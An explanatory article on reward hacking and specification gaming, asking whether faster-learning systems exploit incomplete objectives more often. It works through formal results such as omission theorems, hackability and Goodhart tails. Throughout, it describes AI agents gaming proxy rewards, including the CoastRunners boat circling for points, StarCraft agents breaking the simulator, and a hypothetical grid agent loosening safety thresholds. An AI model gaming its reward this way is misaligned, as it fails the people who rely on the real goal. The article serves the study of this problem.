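# Faster Learning and Misspecified Objectives in Machine Learning

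## Incomplete objectives and the meanings of learning speed

A machine learning system improves by adjusting itself to score better on an objective its designers can measure. What the designers want is usually harder to measure, and the objective tends to omit part of it, so a system can score well and still fail at the job. Researchers have collected examples of this failure since at least the early 1980s. It is less clear whether a system that learns faster is more prone to it.

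The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei about a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect racing ability, so they included the game in an internal benchmark. The agent they trained found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course in the normal way.

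Finishing the race was the *true objective*, which is what the designers want, whether or not they can write it down or measure it. The game score was the *proxy objective*, or proxy reward, the stated and measurable objective they trained the system on. Finishing earned no points. This kind of gap is an *omission*, one form of *misspecification*, which is any difference between the proxy and true objectives that changes which behaviour scores best. Circling in the lagoon was an *exploit*, a particular behaviour that earns proxy reward without doing the intended task. *Reward hacking*, or specification gaming, means gaining proxy reward in a way that fails the true objective. Theorists have since given it formal definitions.

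The exploit depended on the environment as well as the reward rule. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising behaviour in AI systems, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that rewarding an agent for collecting items along a path is a reasonable way to encourage it to follow the path, unless the items respawn. They think the boat would probably not have learned to circle forever if the targets had been laid out slightly differently or there had been no lagoon. A designer who reads only the reward function can therefore miss what it leaves out.

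Designers often adopt a proxy because it makes learning faster, or possible at all. Dharna and colleagues give the example of NetHack, a dungeon game whose goal, "Ascension", is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it back to the surface. A program can easily detect Ascension, but a beginner almost never reaches it, so a reward for Ascension alone gives the beginner nothing to learn from. Researchers commonly train on the game score instead, which rewards killing monsters, collecting gold and descending. In a NetHack competition at the 2021 NeurIPS conference, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there.

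Researchers call this kind of intermediate payment *reward shaping*, and one form of it buys speed without any change in the best solution. As *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) recounts, Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that a designer can pick any function $\phi$ that gives each state of the world a number, add the extra reward

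$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

for each action $a$ that leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and leave the optimal policy as it was. Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor, usually a little below one, that makes later rewards count for less. The reason is a cancellation. Along a path of $T$ steps the discounted extra rewards add up to $\gamma^T\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the path begins and ends and how long it takes, so driving in circles cannot pile it up. The target points in CoastRunners lacked this form. DeepMind (2020) treats them as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy from finishing the race to going in circles.

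### How training turns reward into behaviour

A neural network computes its output from an input and a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. In gradient training, a program estimates how the objective would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves all of them a little in the direction of improvement. One such move is an *update*:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \alpha\, g_k$$

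where $\theta_k$ stands for the parameters after $k$ updates and $g_k$ for the estimated direction of steepest improvement. The number $\alpha$ is the *learning rate*, or step size, which scales how far one update moves the parameters.

In reinforcement learning, a network learns from rewards instead of being given correct answers. The network is a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions or outputs, and its sampled attempts at the task are called *rollouts*. Each rollout receives a *reward*, and the update makes the choices in well-rewarded rollouts more probable. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes this process for a language model learning to solve mathematics problems. Each update uses 48 problems, and the model writes 16 solutions to each, for a total of 768 rollouts. A program scores each solution and subtracts the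 average score of the 16 attempts at that problem. The update then makes solutions that scored above the average more probable and those that scored below it less probable.

This procedure does not use the true objective. If a rollout earns reward through an exploit, the update strengthens the exploit exactly as it would strengthen a correct solution. The update cannot strengthen an exploit that appears in no rollout, however much reward it would have received.

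### What "faster" can mean

*Learning speed* is progress on the proxy per update, per sample or per unit of time. People who call a system a fast learner may mean any of these.

- Larger steps. A higher learning rate moves the parameters further at each update, which means more progress per update until the steps become so large that they overshoot.
- Fewer samples needed. Some learners extract more from each attempt, for instance by reusing old rollouts, and reach a given score after fewer of them.
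- More rollouts per update. The estimate of the best direction becomes less noisy, and rare behaviour is likelier to turn up in the batch. An exploit that occurs in one rollout per thousand has about a 2 percent chance of appearing among 16 rollouts, and about a 54 percent chance among 768.
- More updates per day. Faster hardware can run the very same sequence of updates in less calendar time. The learner is no different, but the people supervising it have fewer hours per update.
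- Adaptation without any weight change. A trained language model can behave differently at the end of a conversation than at the start, because its input includes the earlier attempts and the feedback on them. No update takes place.

Total training is different from learning speed. A run that lasts twice as long at the same speed makes more updates and usually moves the policy further from its starting point. Researchers often measure this distance by KL divergence, which is a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A fast run that stops early may move the policy less than a slow run that lasts much longer.

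Model size is also distinct from learning speed, though the two are harder to separate in practice. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a large model in experiments by Khatri and colleagues matched and then surpassed one with 8 billion parameters on a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. The large model learned faster per unit of compute, but it also differed in architecture and in what it could do before reinforcement learning began. If it had exploited its reward more often, nobody could have attributed that to speed.

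Khatri and colleagues offer a useful way to pull speed and destination apart. They fit the course of a training run with the curve

$$R_C - R_0 = (A - R_0)\cdot\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where $R_C$ is the average pass rate on held-out problems after compute $C$, and $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start. $A$ is the ceiling that the run approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which half the total gain has arrived, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. Two runs can share $A$ and differ in $B$ and $C_{\text{mid}}$: same ceiling, reached sooner. Or they can differ in $A$.

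In a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours and varied the training recipe, some choices mainly changed how fast the model learned, while others changed the ceiling it reached. A scheme that reduced machine idle time reached nearly the same ceiling with much less compute. The order of the problems and the method of normalising scores also mainly affected speed. Higher numerical precision in the network's last layer, however, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some recipes that led at small compute fell behind at large compute, so early performance is a poor guide to final performance. The study also found that larger batches start more slowly per unit of compute but end higher, even though each update uses more data, so claims about learning speed need to specify which resource is being measured.

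These curves provide limited evidence about reward hacking because the pass rate is itself the proxy. Two policies could follow the same curve to the same ceiling, one by solving the problems and the other by satisfying the checker.

### The claim that efficiency backfires

*Goodhart's law* underlies the suspicion of fast learners. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers put pressure on it for purposes of control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later popularised the version most people quote, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, argue that the effect matters more as more power goes into optimising the proxy. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking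 in the Era of Large Models*, describe how the effect develops during training. Early on, a high proxy reward goes together with real quality. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial marks of quality dominate the score.

The clearest general statement of the worry about efficiency is a 2022 essay by the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, *Too much efficiency makes everything worse*. It starts from overfitting. Someone who wants a program to label new pictures correctly has to train it on a fixed collection of old ones, so performance on the old pictures serves as a proxy for performance on new ones. At first both improve. Then performance on new pictures stalls, which is Goodhart's law in its ordinary form. If training continues, it often gets worse, while the fit to the old pictures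 keeps improving. Sohl-Dickstein calls this decline the strong version of the law and thinks it holds almost everywhere. In his example, a society that becomes very efficient at raising test scores ends up with worse education than it had before.

In that argument, "efficiency" means both how few resources an optimiser uses and how far it ends up going, but the analogy with overfitting supports a conclusion only about how far it goes. Early stopping, which Sohl-Dickstein rates as the most effective single defence against catastrophic overfitting, illustrates this. The designer tracks a separate measure of performance during training and stops when it begins to fall. A learner that is twice as fast reaches that point in half the time, but if the designer also checks twice as often, training stops in the same place and the extra speed does no harm. Time becomes important only near the end of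 the essay, where Sohl-Dickstein expects AI to bring greater efficiency at almost all tasks over a very short period, with many side effects arriving together just as people become less able to cooperate on remedies.

More optimising ability does not always hurt, even on Sohl-Dickstein's own evidence. In a toy experiment, three models are fitted to the same ten data points. The model with 4 parameters cannot pass through all the points and gives a smooth approximation. The model with 10 parameters can only just fit them all, and it does so by swinging to extreme values elsewhere. The model with 10,000 parameters fits every point and stays smooth in between. Because the damage is worst at the intermediate size, the essay lists both less capacity and more capacity among its remedies. Sohl-Dickstein adds that researchers only partly understand the causes. The experiment varied the number of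 parameters, so it has no bearing on learning speed itself.

Other writers doubt that decline is the normal case. The essay *Constructing Goodhart* tries to build a simple model in which optimising a nearly correct proxy is worse than not optimising at all, and finds this surprisingly difficult. When the proxy is a noisy measurement of the true value, optimising it harder still helps on average under a wide range of conditions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure, meaning how often very large gaps occur, and that long tails favour harm to the goal. They also distinguish a weak version of Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising the measure is merely useless. These results make "almost everywhere" look too strong. They also concern how hard a learner optimises rather than how fast it learns, and a slow learner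 with enough time can optimise very hard.

### Four claims about speed

OpenAI described the behaviour of one trained agent and did not compare a fast learner with a slow one. The boat example is therefore consistent with several accounts of how learning speed might matter, and testing those accounts requires different experiments.

Faster learning may reach the same solution sooner. Theory supports taking this as the default, because when steps are small, gradient training follows a nearly smooth path, and a run with twice the learning rate and half the updates ends near the same point. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026), a browser tool for teaching reinforcement learning, provides an example small enough to check against an exact answer. An agent crosses a grid of 25 cells to a goal worth 10 points, losing 10 if it falls into a pit and 0.1 per step. Jueng trained it with learning rates of 0.05,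 0.3 and 0.9, using ten random seeds for each, and every setting converged on the best possible return of 9.3. The smallest rate was visibly slower, and the largest was noisier at first. The reward in that test omitted nothing, and Jueng warns that nearly everything works on so small a grid. The claim that faster learning reaches the same solution sooner would fail if fast and slow runs with equal proxy reward differed on the true objective, or if *hacking onset*, the first training step at which a set share of rollouts (often half) exploits the reward, came no earlier in the faster run.

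Speed may instead lead to a different solution. Large steps could carry a policy past a solution where a slower run would have settled. The new solution need not be worse, and a second experiment by Jueng shows how easily bad behaviour can be misread. Jueng raised the reward for falling into a pit from −10 to +5, and the agent ended in a pit in all ten runs. The agent had optimised its reward too little, though the result could be mistaken for reward hacking. By exact calculation, the route to the goal was still worth 6.38 at the start under the edited reward, and the pit only about 4.0. The pit was closer and ended the episode, so the agent seldom found the goal. At +20 the pit was the best choice under the written reward, and all ten runs again ended there. The pit becomes the better choice at a reward of about 7.8. Jueng changed the reward but not the learner, so the experiment does not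 show what a faster learner would have done at +5. It does show that bad behaviour in a slow run may be a failure to learn, which better learning might fix. Runs at several speeds, compared at equal proxy reward, would count against the claim that speed changes the solution if the rate of exploitation differed no more between speeds than between random seeds.

A third possibility is that fast learners discover exploits more often. An agent can only repeat what it has stumbled on, so a boat that never entered the lagoon would never learn to circle there. Researchers can test this possibility by measuring the share of runs that find the exploit. If a fast learner finds it in more runs, the reason may be that it generates more rollouts in a day. Giving the slow learner the same number of rollouts would settle this. If the shares become equal, the number of attempts explains the difference, and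 speed only made those attempts happen sooner. If the fast learner finds the exploit no more often even in equal calendar time, the claim is wrong.

Finally, designers repair proxies once they notice an exploit, but the repair may come too late. In a StarCraft II benchmark that Dharna and colleagues describe, the designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, and the agents learned to let certain enemies regrow their shields and then damage them again. After the designers patched this, the agents broke the simulator. People need time to notice, diagnose and fix each exploit, and a learner that makes more updates in that time has more opportunity to settle into it. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have kept the boat from circling, though the post reports no test of the idea. If late correction is the problem, the damage should depend on the number of updates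 between checks. Evidence against this would be a faster learner that, with the same schedule of checks, does no more harm before the repair than a slower one and is no harder to retrain afterward.

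## Why optimising an incomplete objective can damage what it omits

Optimising an objective puts what it omits at risk when the omitted things draw on the same resources as the rewarded ones, because the system can then gain more of what is rewarded by giving up some of what is omitted. Omission alone does not create this risk. For example, a cleaning robot whose reward does not depend on the colour of the walls will normally leave the walls alone.

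*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this competition mathematically. The state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes, $s_1, \dots, s_L$, and the designer's true utility $U(s)$ rises with each. Resources are limited, so only states that satisfy $C(s) \le 0$ are possible. $C$ also rises with each attribute, so once the resources are fully in use, more of one attribute means less of at least one other. Each attribute $i$ has a minimum value $b_i$. The designer writes a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and a machine changes the world bit by bit until the proxy is as high as possible. The model assumes almost nothing else about how the machine works.

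Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, so true utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being extremely hard, so the designer puts only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, that the two in the proxy start at 1, and that the two omitted ones start at 7. True utility is then 16. As the machine shifts resources towards the proxy, all four attributes pass through 5, where true utility reaches its maximum of 20. The proxy keeps rising until its two attributes reach about 7.07 and the omitted ones fall to zero. True utility is then 14.1, less than at the start. The researchers tried every pair of attributes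 as the proxy, and each pair eventually produced a net loss.

Such a proxy looks sound partly because optimising it helps at first. *Constructing Goodhart* explains this early gain with the old story of a Soviet factory that planners judged by the number of nails it made. If the factory's mould is so large that the nails are useless, a smaller mould improves both the number of nails and their usefulness. People usually find such improvements quickly because nobody objects to them. After that, only trade-offs remain, and the factory has to make smaller nails to make more of them. Even this can help for a while if the factory had been making too few.

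### The omission theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem applies to any proxy that increases with each attribute it includes. If the optimisation converges to some state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. This would increase the proxy, so the optimisation could not yet have converged. The argument holds however much the designer values the omitted attribute.

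Gains in other attributes may still outweigh the loss when an omitted attribute falls to its floor. The second theorem gives two conditions under which optimising an incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility down to any chosen level $u$ or below, however low $u$ is. First, for every level of utility, the possible states that reach that level must form a *compact* set, which here means roughly that a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. Second, the floor of an omitted attribute must be low enough for the chosen $u$.

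The proof starts with the possible states whose true utility is at least $u$. Compactness guarantees that one of them has the highest proxy score. From that state, the machine can again lower an omitted attribute and raise a named one, provided the floor leaves room, and so reach a higher score. Any state with a higher score must have true utility below $u$, because the old maximum was the highest score among all states with utility of at least $u$. Complete optimisation eventually passes that maximum, so true utility falls below $u$.

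To illustrate the conditions with two attributes, let the true utility be $x + y$, the proxy be $x$ alone, and the constraint be $e^x + e^y \le 2$. The best state is $x = y = 0$, with utility 0. If $y$ has a floor of −1, optimising the proxy raises $x$ to 0.49 and lowers utility to −0.51. If the floor is −10, $x$ reaches only 0.69, and utility falls to −9.3. The machine has given up nine more units of $y$ for a fifth of a unit of $x$. If the constraint is instead $x + y \le 0$, lowering $y$ by one unit allows $x$ to rise by one unit. Utility then stays at 0 however far the machine lowers $y$, and compactness fails.

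The theorem therefore needs something like diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it,

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i},$$

and show that compactness follows if sensitivity keeps falling towards zero as an attribute grows, together with two technical conditions. This seems plausible for most things people value. The second requirement, a low enough floor, is easier to doubt. In the recommender with floors at zero, true utility ends at 14.1, only about 1.9 below where it started. A reviewer for the NeurIPS conference (2020) summarised the theorem as saying, roughly, that an optimal agent does arbitrarily badly if the space contains an arbitrarily bad region. Whether a real task contains one is a fact about the task, and the conference's summary of the reviews recorded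 a concern about how far the results apply to current systems.

The problem disappears if the machine cannot change the omitted attributes at all. The designer can then write a proxy that treats them as constants, and every improvement in the proxy is a real improvement. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is difficult to get a machine to leave alone a large set of things that nobody has listed.

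*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) reaches a milder conclusion from different assumptions. It adapts a 1991 model by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, in which a worker with several duties shifts effort towards the ones an employer can measure. In the adapted model, an AI system has a fixed budget of effort and responds partly to its evaluation and partly to the designer's real priorities. The paper proves that the system never gives an unevaluated aspect of quality more effort than the designer would, and usually gives it less. For example, suppose two aspects are equally valuable, the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluator scores only the first, at its true value. If the evaluation and the real priorities have equal influence, the unscored aspect's share of effort falls from 50 to 20 percent, but total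 value falls by only about 5 percent. As in the model above, the system neglects what the evaluator omits, but the result is ruinous only if the omitted aspects can fall as low as that model allows.

### When a proxy is hackable

The omission theorem is about where full optimisation ends. In practice training often stops earlier, and a designer might want to know that no improvement on the proxy, at any stage, can make things worse. In 2022 Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this demand into the first formal definition of reward hacking. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the expected proxy reward of a policy $\pi$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for its expected true reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if the set of available policies contains a pair $\pi, \pi'$ with

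$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy is *unhackable* if no move from one policy $\pi$ to another $\pi'$ improves the proxy objective while worsening the true objective.

They illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose first that the owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more.

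Now suppose the proxy gives a reward of 1 for every room, so it omits only the differences in value between rooms. Whether this is safe depends on how large those differences are.

| Rooms cleaned | Proxy reward | True value if rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 | True value if rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
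| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| All three | 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

If the three rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, any two are worth more than any one, so a higher proxy reward always goes with a higher true value. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the attic and bedroom together earn twice the proxy reward of the kitchen alone but are worth only 2.5. Raising the kitchen's value therefore makes the proxy hackable, even though the proxy doesn't include that value.

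A hackable proxy does not always lead to a bad final result. A robot that learns to clean all three rooms maximises both the proxy and the true value, so the bad exchange was at most a temporary stage in its learning. The exchange becomes the final result only if something prevents the robot from cleaning all three rooms, such as a battery that lasts for either the kitchen or the two smaller rooms. Without such a limit, further optimisation repairs the damage, whereas in the omission theorem further optimisation causes it.

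Almost every proxy becomes hackable once the robot may act at random. In the earlier safe case, the rooms were worth 1, 1.5 and 2. A robot that always cleans just the kitchen earns an expected proxy reward of 1 and an expected true value of 2. A robot that always cleans the attic, and also cleans the bedroom half the time, earns a higher expected proxy reward of 1.5 but a lower expected true value of 1.75. The proxy was safe earlier only because the comparison excluded this kind of random behaviour.

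Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. When every *stochastic* policy is available, meaning every rule that assigns probabilities to actions, a proxy is unhackable only in degenerate cases, where either the proxy or the true reward is the same for all policies, or both rank all policies identically. This is because a policy's expected reward is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits counting for less. The sum is linear in those frequencies, so it has a single direction of steepest increase. If that direction differs between the proxy and the true reward, some small change in the frequencies raises one and lowers the other. When policies can vary a little in every direction, some policy makes that change.

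*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) applies the same geometry to errors in an agent's model of its environment, where the sum is no longer linear. If, at some policy, moving in some direction raises one value and lowers the other, then some pair of nearby policies has opposite rankings under the two values.

Skalse and colleagues also tried narrowing the set of policies. Keeping only policies that come close to the best proxy reward, or only those with almost no randomness, does not help, because policies in both sets can still vary in every direction. By contrast, a useful unhackable proxy does exist for a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this result slightly by requiring that the policies' visiting frequencies not all lie on one line. Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning usually output probabilities, so the discouraging result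 is more relevant to them.

This is only weakly discouraging, however. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition counts a reversal of 0.25 in a cleaning robot the same as a catastrophe, and it includes pairs of policies that no training run would encounter. They note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way, so the existence of a policy that does so but scores poorly at dishwashing is no cause for worry.

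### Light and heavy tails

How bad an exchange is, and how likely, depends on the size of the gap between proxy and goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study this with a very simple model. Each option has a true value $G$ and a measured value

$$M = G + \xi,$$

where $\xi$ is an error, at first assumed to be independent of $G$. To optimise is to keep only the top fraction $\alpha$ of options by measured value, and to optimise harder is to make $\alpha$ smaller.

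An option can rank highest because it is good or because the error in its score is large. Which is likelier depends on the *tails* of the distributions of the goal and the error. A normal distribution has light tails, so extreme values quickly become rare. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* notes that fewer than 1 percent of the values at least four standard deviations above the mean are also at least five above it. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values become rare more slowly. For example, if the chance of exceeding $x$ falls as $1/x^3$, about half of the values above 4 are also above 5. When the error has a much heavier tail than the goal, selecting only the highest-scoring options mostly picks ones with large errors.

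El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish the *weak* and *strong* forms of Goodhart's law by how the goal correlates with the measure among the options that remain after selection on the measure. The correlation falls to about zero in the weak form and turns negative in the strong form, where further selection is harmful. They find the weak form when the goal is bounded and the measure's error is exponentially distributed, with the expected goal rising and then levelling off. When the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation also fades, but extremely slowly, and the expected goal keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this last case benign in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*.

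The strong form appears when the goal is bounded and the error follows a power law, a distribution whose density falls as $x^{-\beta}$. Among options with measured value of at least $m$, those with true value $g$ have an average measured value of

$$m + \frac{m-g}{\beta-2}$$

once $m$ is large. This goes down as $g$ goes up. A poor option needs a large error to pass the threshold at all, and large power-law errors tend to overshoot by a lot, so the worse options finish above the better ones. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical example, the expected goal first rises with selection and then drops sharply, back to its level with no selection at all.

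A high correlation before selection does not guarantee that strict selection is safe. For errors of this kind, they estimate that selection can become counterproductive when the fraction of options selected falls below $\alpha = \sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation over all options. At a correlation of 0.9, this threshold is about the top half. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. The damage may also appear only under extreme selection. In one of their examples, where both goal and error follow power laws and the error has the thicker tail, the strong form appears only when about one in four million options is selected, so a test with a thousand candidates would not reveal it.

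According to *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, if errors are independent, selection never does worse on average than picking an option at random. But that could still be a large loss if the current situation is much better than random. The independence assumption is also doubtful. A commenter on the post objects that a proxy usually fails by working in familiar circumstances and breaking down elsewhere. For example, smiling faces ordinarily indicate happy people, but they would not in a world full of artificial faces.

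Omitting attributes breaks the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. In the recommender, the measured value is revenue plus engagement quality and the goal is the sum of all four attributes, so the error is minus the sum of diversity and well-being. It is largest where those two are lowest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when errors depend on the goal, the expected goal can fall without limit, even if the errors average zero at every level of the goal. This happens when the error's tail is heaviest where the goal is lowest. Majka and El-Mhamdi give another example, in which large errors tend to accompany a low goal and selection drives the goal to its minimum. A lighter tail makes the goal fall faster in their example, so heavier tails are not worse under every kind of dependence.

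A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how one wrong number can create a gap between measure and goal. An algorithm makes 100 recommendations to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the user has already consumed. The measure is based on a model of this user that underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, measure and goal had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the best measured score, 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, while the best available goal score was 56,539. The simulation is deliberately crude, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not offer it as evidence about real recommenders. For language models, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that heavy-tailed errors can also make a standard penalty on moving far from the original model ineffective.

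### What the results imply about speed

None of these theorems compares a fast learner with a slow one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model includes time as the variable $t$ along the machine's path $s(t)$, but the omission theorem depends only on where the path eventually leads. A machine that follows $s(2t)$ visits the same states in half the time. In the recommender example, both machines pass through the best total of 20 and finish at 14.1. At any given time the faster machine is further along, which can make its total higher or lower than the slower one's. It may have reached 20 while the slower machine is still at 17, or 14.1 while the slower machine is at 20.

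Selection works the same way. Suppose a strong Goodhart effect appears when a system picks the best of four million candidates. A system that generates and scores a thousand candidates per second reaches that point in a little over an hour, and one that manages ten per second needs nearly five days. If both stop after a million candidates, neither reaches it. As the post on catastrophic Goodhart cautions, this applies only loosely to gradient training, which does more than pick the best of many samples.

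Skalse and colleagues make no assumption about the path that optimisation takes through the available policies. They suggest that future work should account for how likely optimisation is to encounter each pair of policies that the proxy and the true objective rank in opposite order. If larger steps made these encounters more frequent, learning speed would matter in its own right, but the definition of hackability doesn't determine whether they do.

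A claim about speed therefore needs a further premise beyond these results. Two candidates concern how people oversee the learner as well as the learner itself. The first is that they stop it at a fixed deadline, so a faster learner goes further before then. The second is that they correct it on a fixed schedule. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that updating the proxy repeatedly can keep true utility rising, but only if the world changes little between updates.

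Greater capability can also make an incomplete objective more harmful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent that knows its environment and fully maximises a fixed proxy for outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, the agent does worse than an untrained policy unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about the true objective. In one imagined example, a coding agent runs an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, which raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent could hardly get such a change accepted. The main theorem makes the extreme assumption that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, but a second version allows groups of similar outcomes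 to share a value.

The same paper proves that limited optimisation can be better than none, a result that Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. The agent maximises

$$\lambda \cdot (\text{expected proxy reward}) - (\text{KL divergence from the starting policies}),$$

where $\lambda$ is the optimisation pressure. Even if the proxy can contain only a little information about the true objective, some proxy and some positive $\lambda$ improve on the starting point, provided that the equally promising starting policies do not all turn out equally good. The dial in this result is distance. Marklund and colleagues list early stopping as one practical way to turn it down, which makes training time a stand-in for how far the policy has moved. The stand-in holds only at a given learning rate.

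## Distance travelled and time taken

As the recommender example showed, a faster learner on the same path can be ahead of or behind a slower one, depending on when they are compared.

A smaller example lets us follow both learners step by step. The true value is $\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{y}$, and the proxy is $x$ alone. Both quantities start at 2, and a budget keeps $x+y$ from exceeding 10. Each learner raises $x by a fixed amount at each step. At first, $x$ grows while $y$ stays at 2. Once $x$ reaches 8, the budget is fully used, and each further unit of $x$ reduces $y$ by one. The true value rises from 2.83 at the start to 4.24 at $x=8$, then falls to 3.16 at $x=10$, where $y$ is 0.

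| Step | $x$ and $y$, moving 1 a step | True value | $x$ and $y$, moving 0.5 a step | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 2 | 2.83 | 2 and 2 | 2.83 |
| 4 | 6 and 2 | 3.86 | 4 and 2 | 3.41 |
| 6 | 8 and 2 | 4.24 | 5 and 2 | 3.65 |
| 7 | 9 and 1 | 4.00 | 5.5 and 2 | 3.76 |
| 8 | 10 and 0 | 3.16 | 6 and 2 | 3.86 |
| 12 | 10 and 0 | 3.16 | 8 and 2 | 4.24 |
| 16 | 10 and 0 | 3.16 | 10 and 0 | 3.16 |

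The fast learner leads by 4.24 to 3.65 at step 6 but trails by 3.16 to 3.86 at step 8, so an experimenter could report that speed helps or harms depending on which of these steps both runs stopped at. At equal $x$ the learners are identical. The slow learner at step 12 is where the fast one was at step 6, and from step 16 both are in the same bad final state. Neither reaches the best available value, 4.47 at $x=y=5$, because raising $y$ earns no proxy reward.

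True value does not necessarily start to fall as soon as the budget binds. If $y$ had started at 6, the budget would have bound at $x=4$, but true value would have kept rising very slightly until $x=5$.

### Why the path turns

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that the same geometry appears in reinforcement learning generally. Like Skalse and colleagues, they describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, so the proxy and the true reward each have a single direction of steepest increase. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, the frequencies policies can achieve form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never act at random. Karwowski and colleagues assume that most training methods roughly follow the proxy's steepest climb.

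If that climb starts inside the solid, it follows a straight line until it reaches a face. The true reward rises along this line as long as the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. Because the path cannot leave the solid, it then follows the face in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest, and the true reward can start to fall.

Suppose, in two dimensions, that the true direction is 50 degrees from the proxy's and the path has to turn 60 degrees. If the path turns away from the true direction, it ends up 110 degrees from it, and the true reward falls. If the path turns towards the true direction, it ends up only 10 degrees from it, and the true reward rises faster than before. In the example with $x$ and $y$, the face is the budget line. When the path reaches this line, the direction that would raise true value fastest is about 63 degrees from the proxy's, and the path turns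 45 degrees away from that true direction.

The faces of the feasible region that a long climb meets divide the path into segments. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy reward gained per unit of distance never increases from one segment to the next. Late in training the path may run nearly at right angles to the proxy's direction, so even a modest difference between the proxy and the true reward can make the true reward fall. This explanation of why harm tends to come late does not depend on how quickly the learner got there.

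To see how often true reward falls as optimisation increases, they generated small artificial environments: grids, cliff edges, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. For each environment, they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, and blended the two in varying proportions to make ten proxies. They computed the best policy for each proxy at many levels of optimisation pressure, from nearly random behaviour to full optimisation. True reward rose and then dropped in 19.3 percent of the experiments. The drop was larger when the proxy was further from the true reward, when the agent had more actions to choose from, and when the agent gave more weight to the distant future. The number of states made no clear difference.

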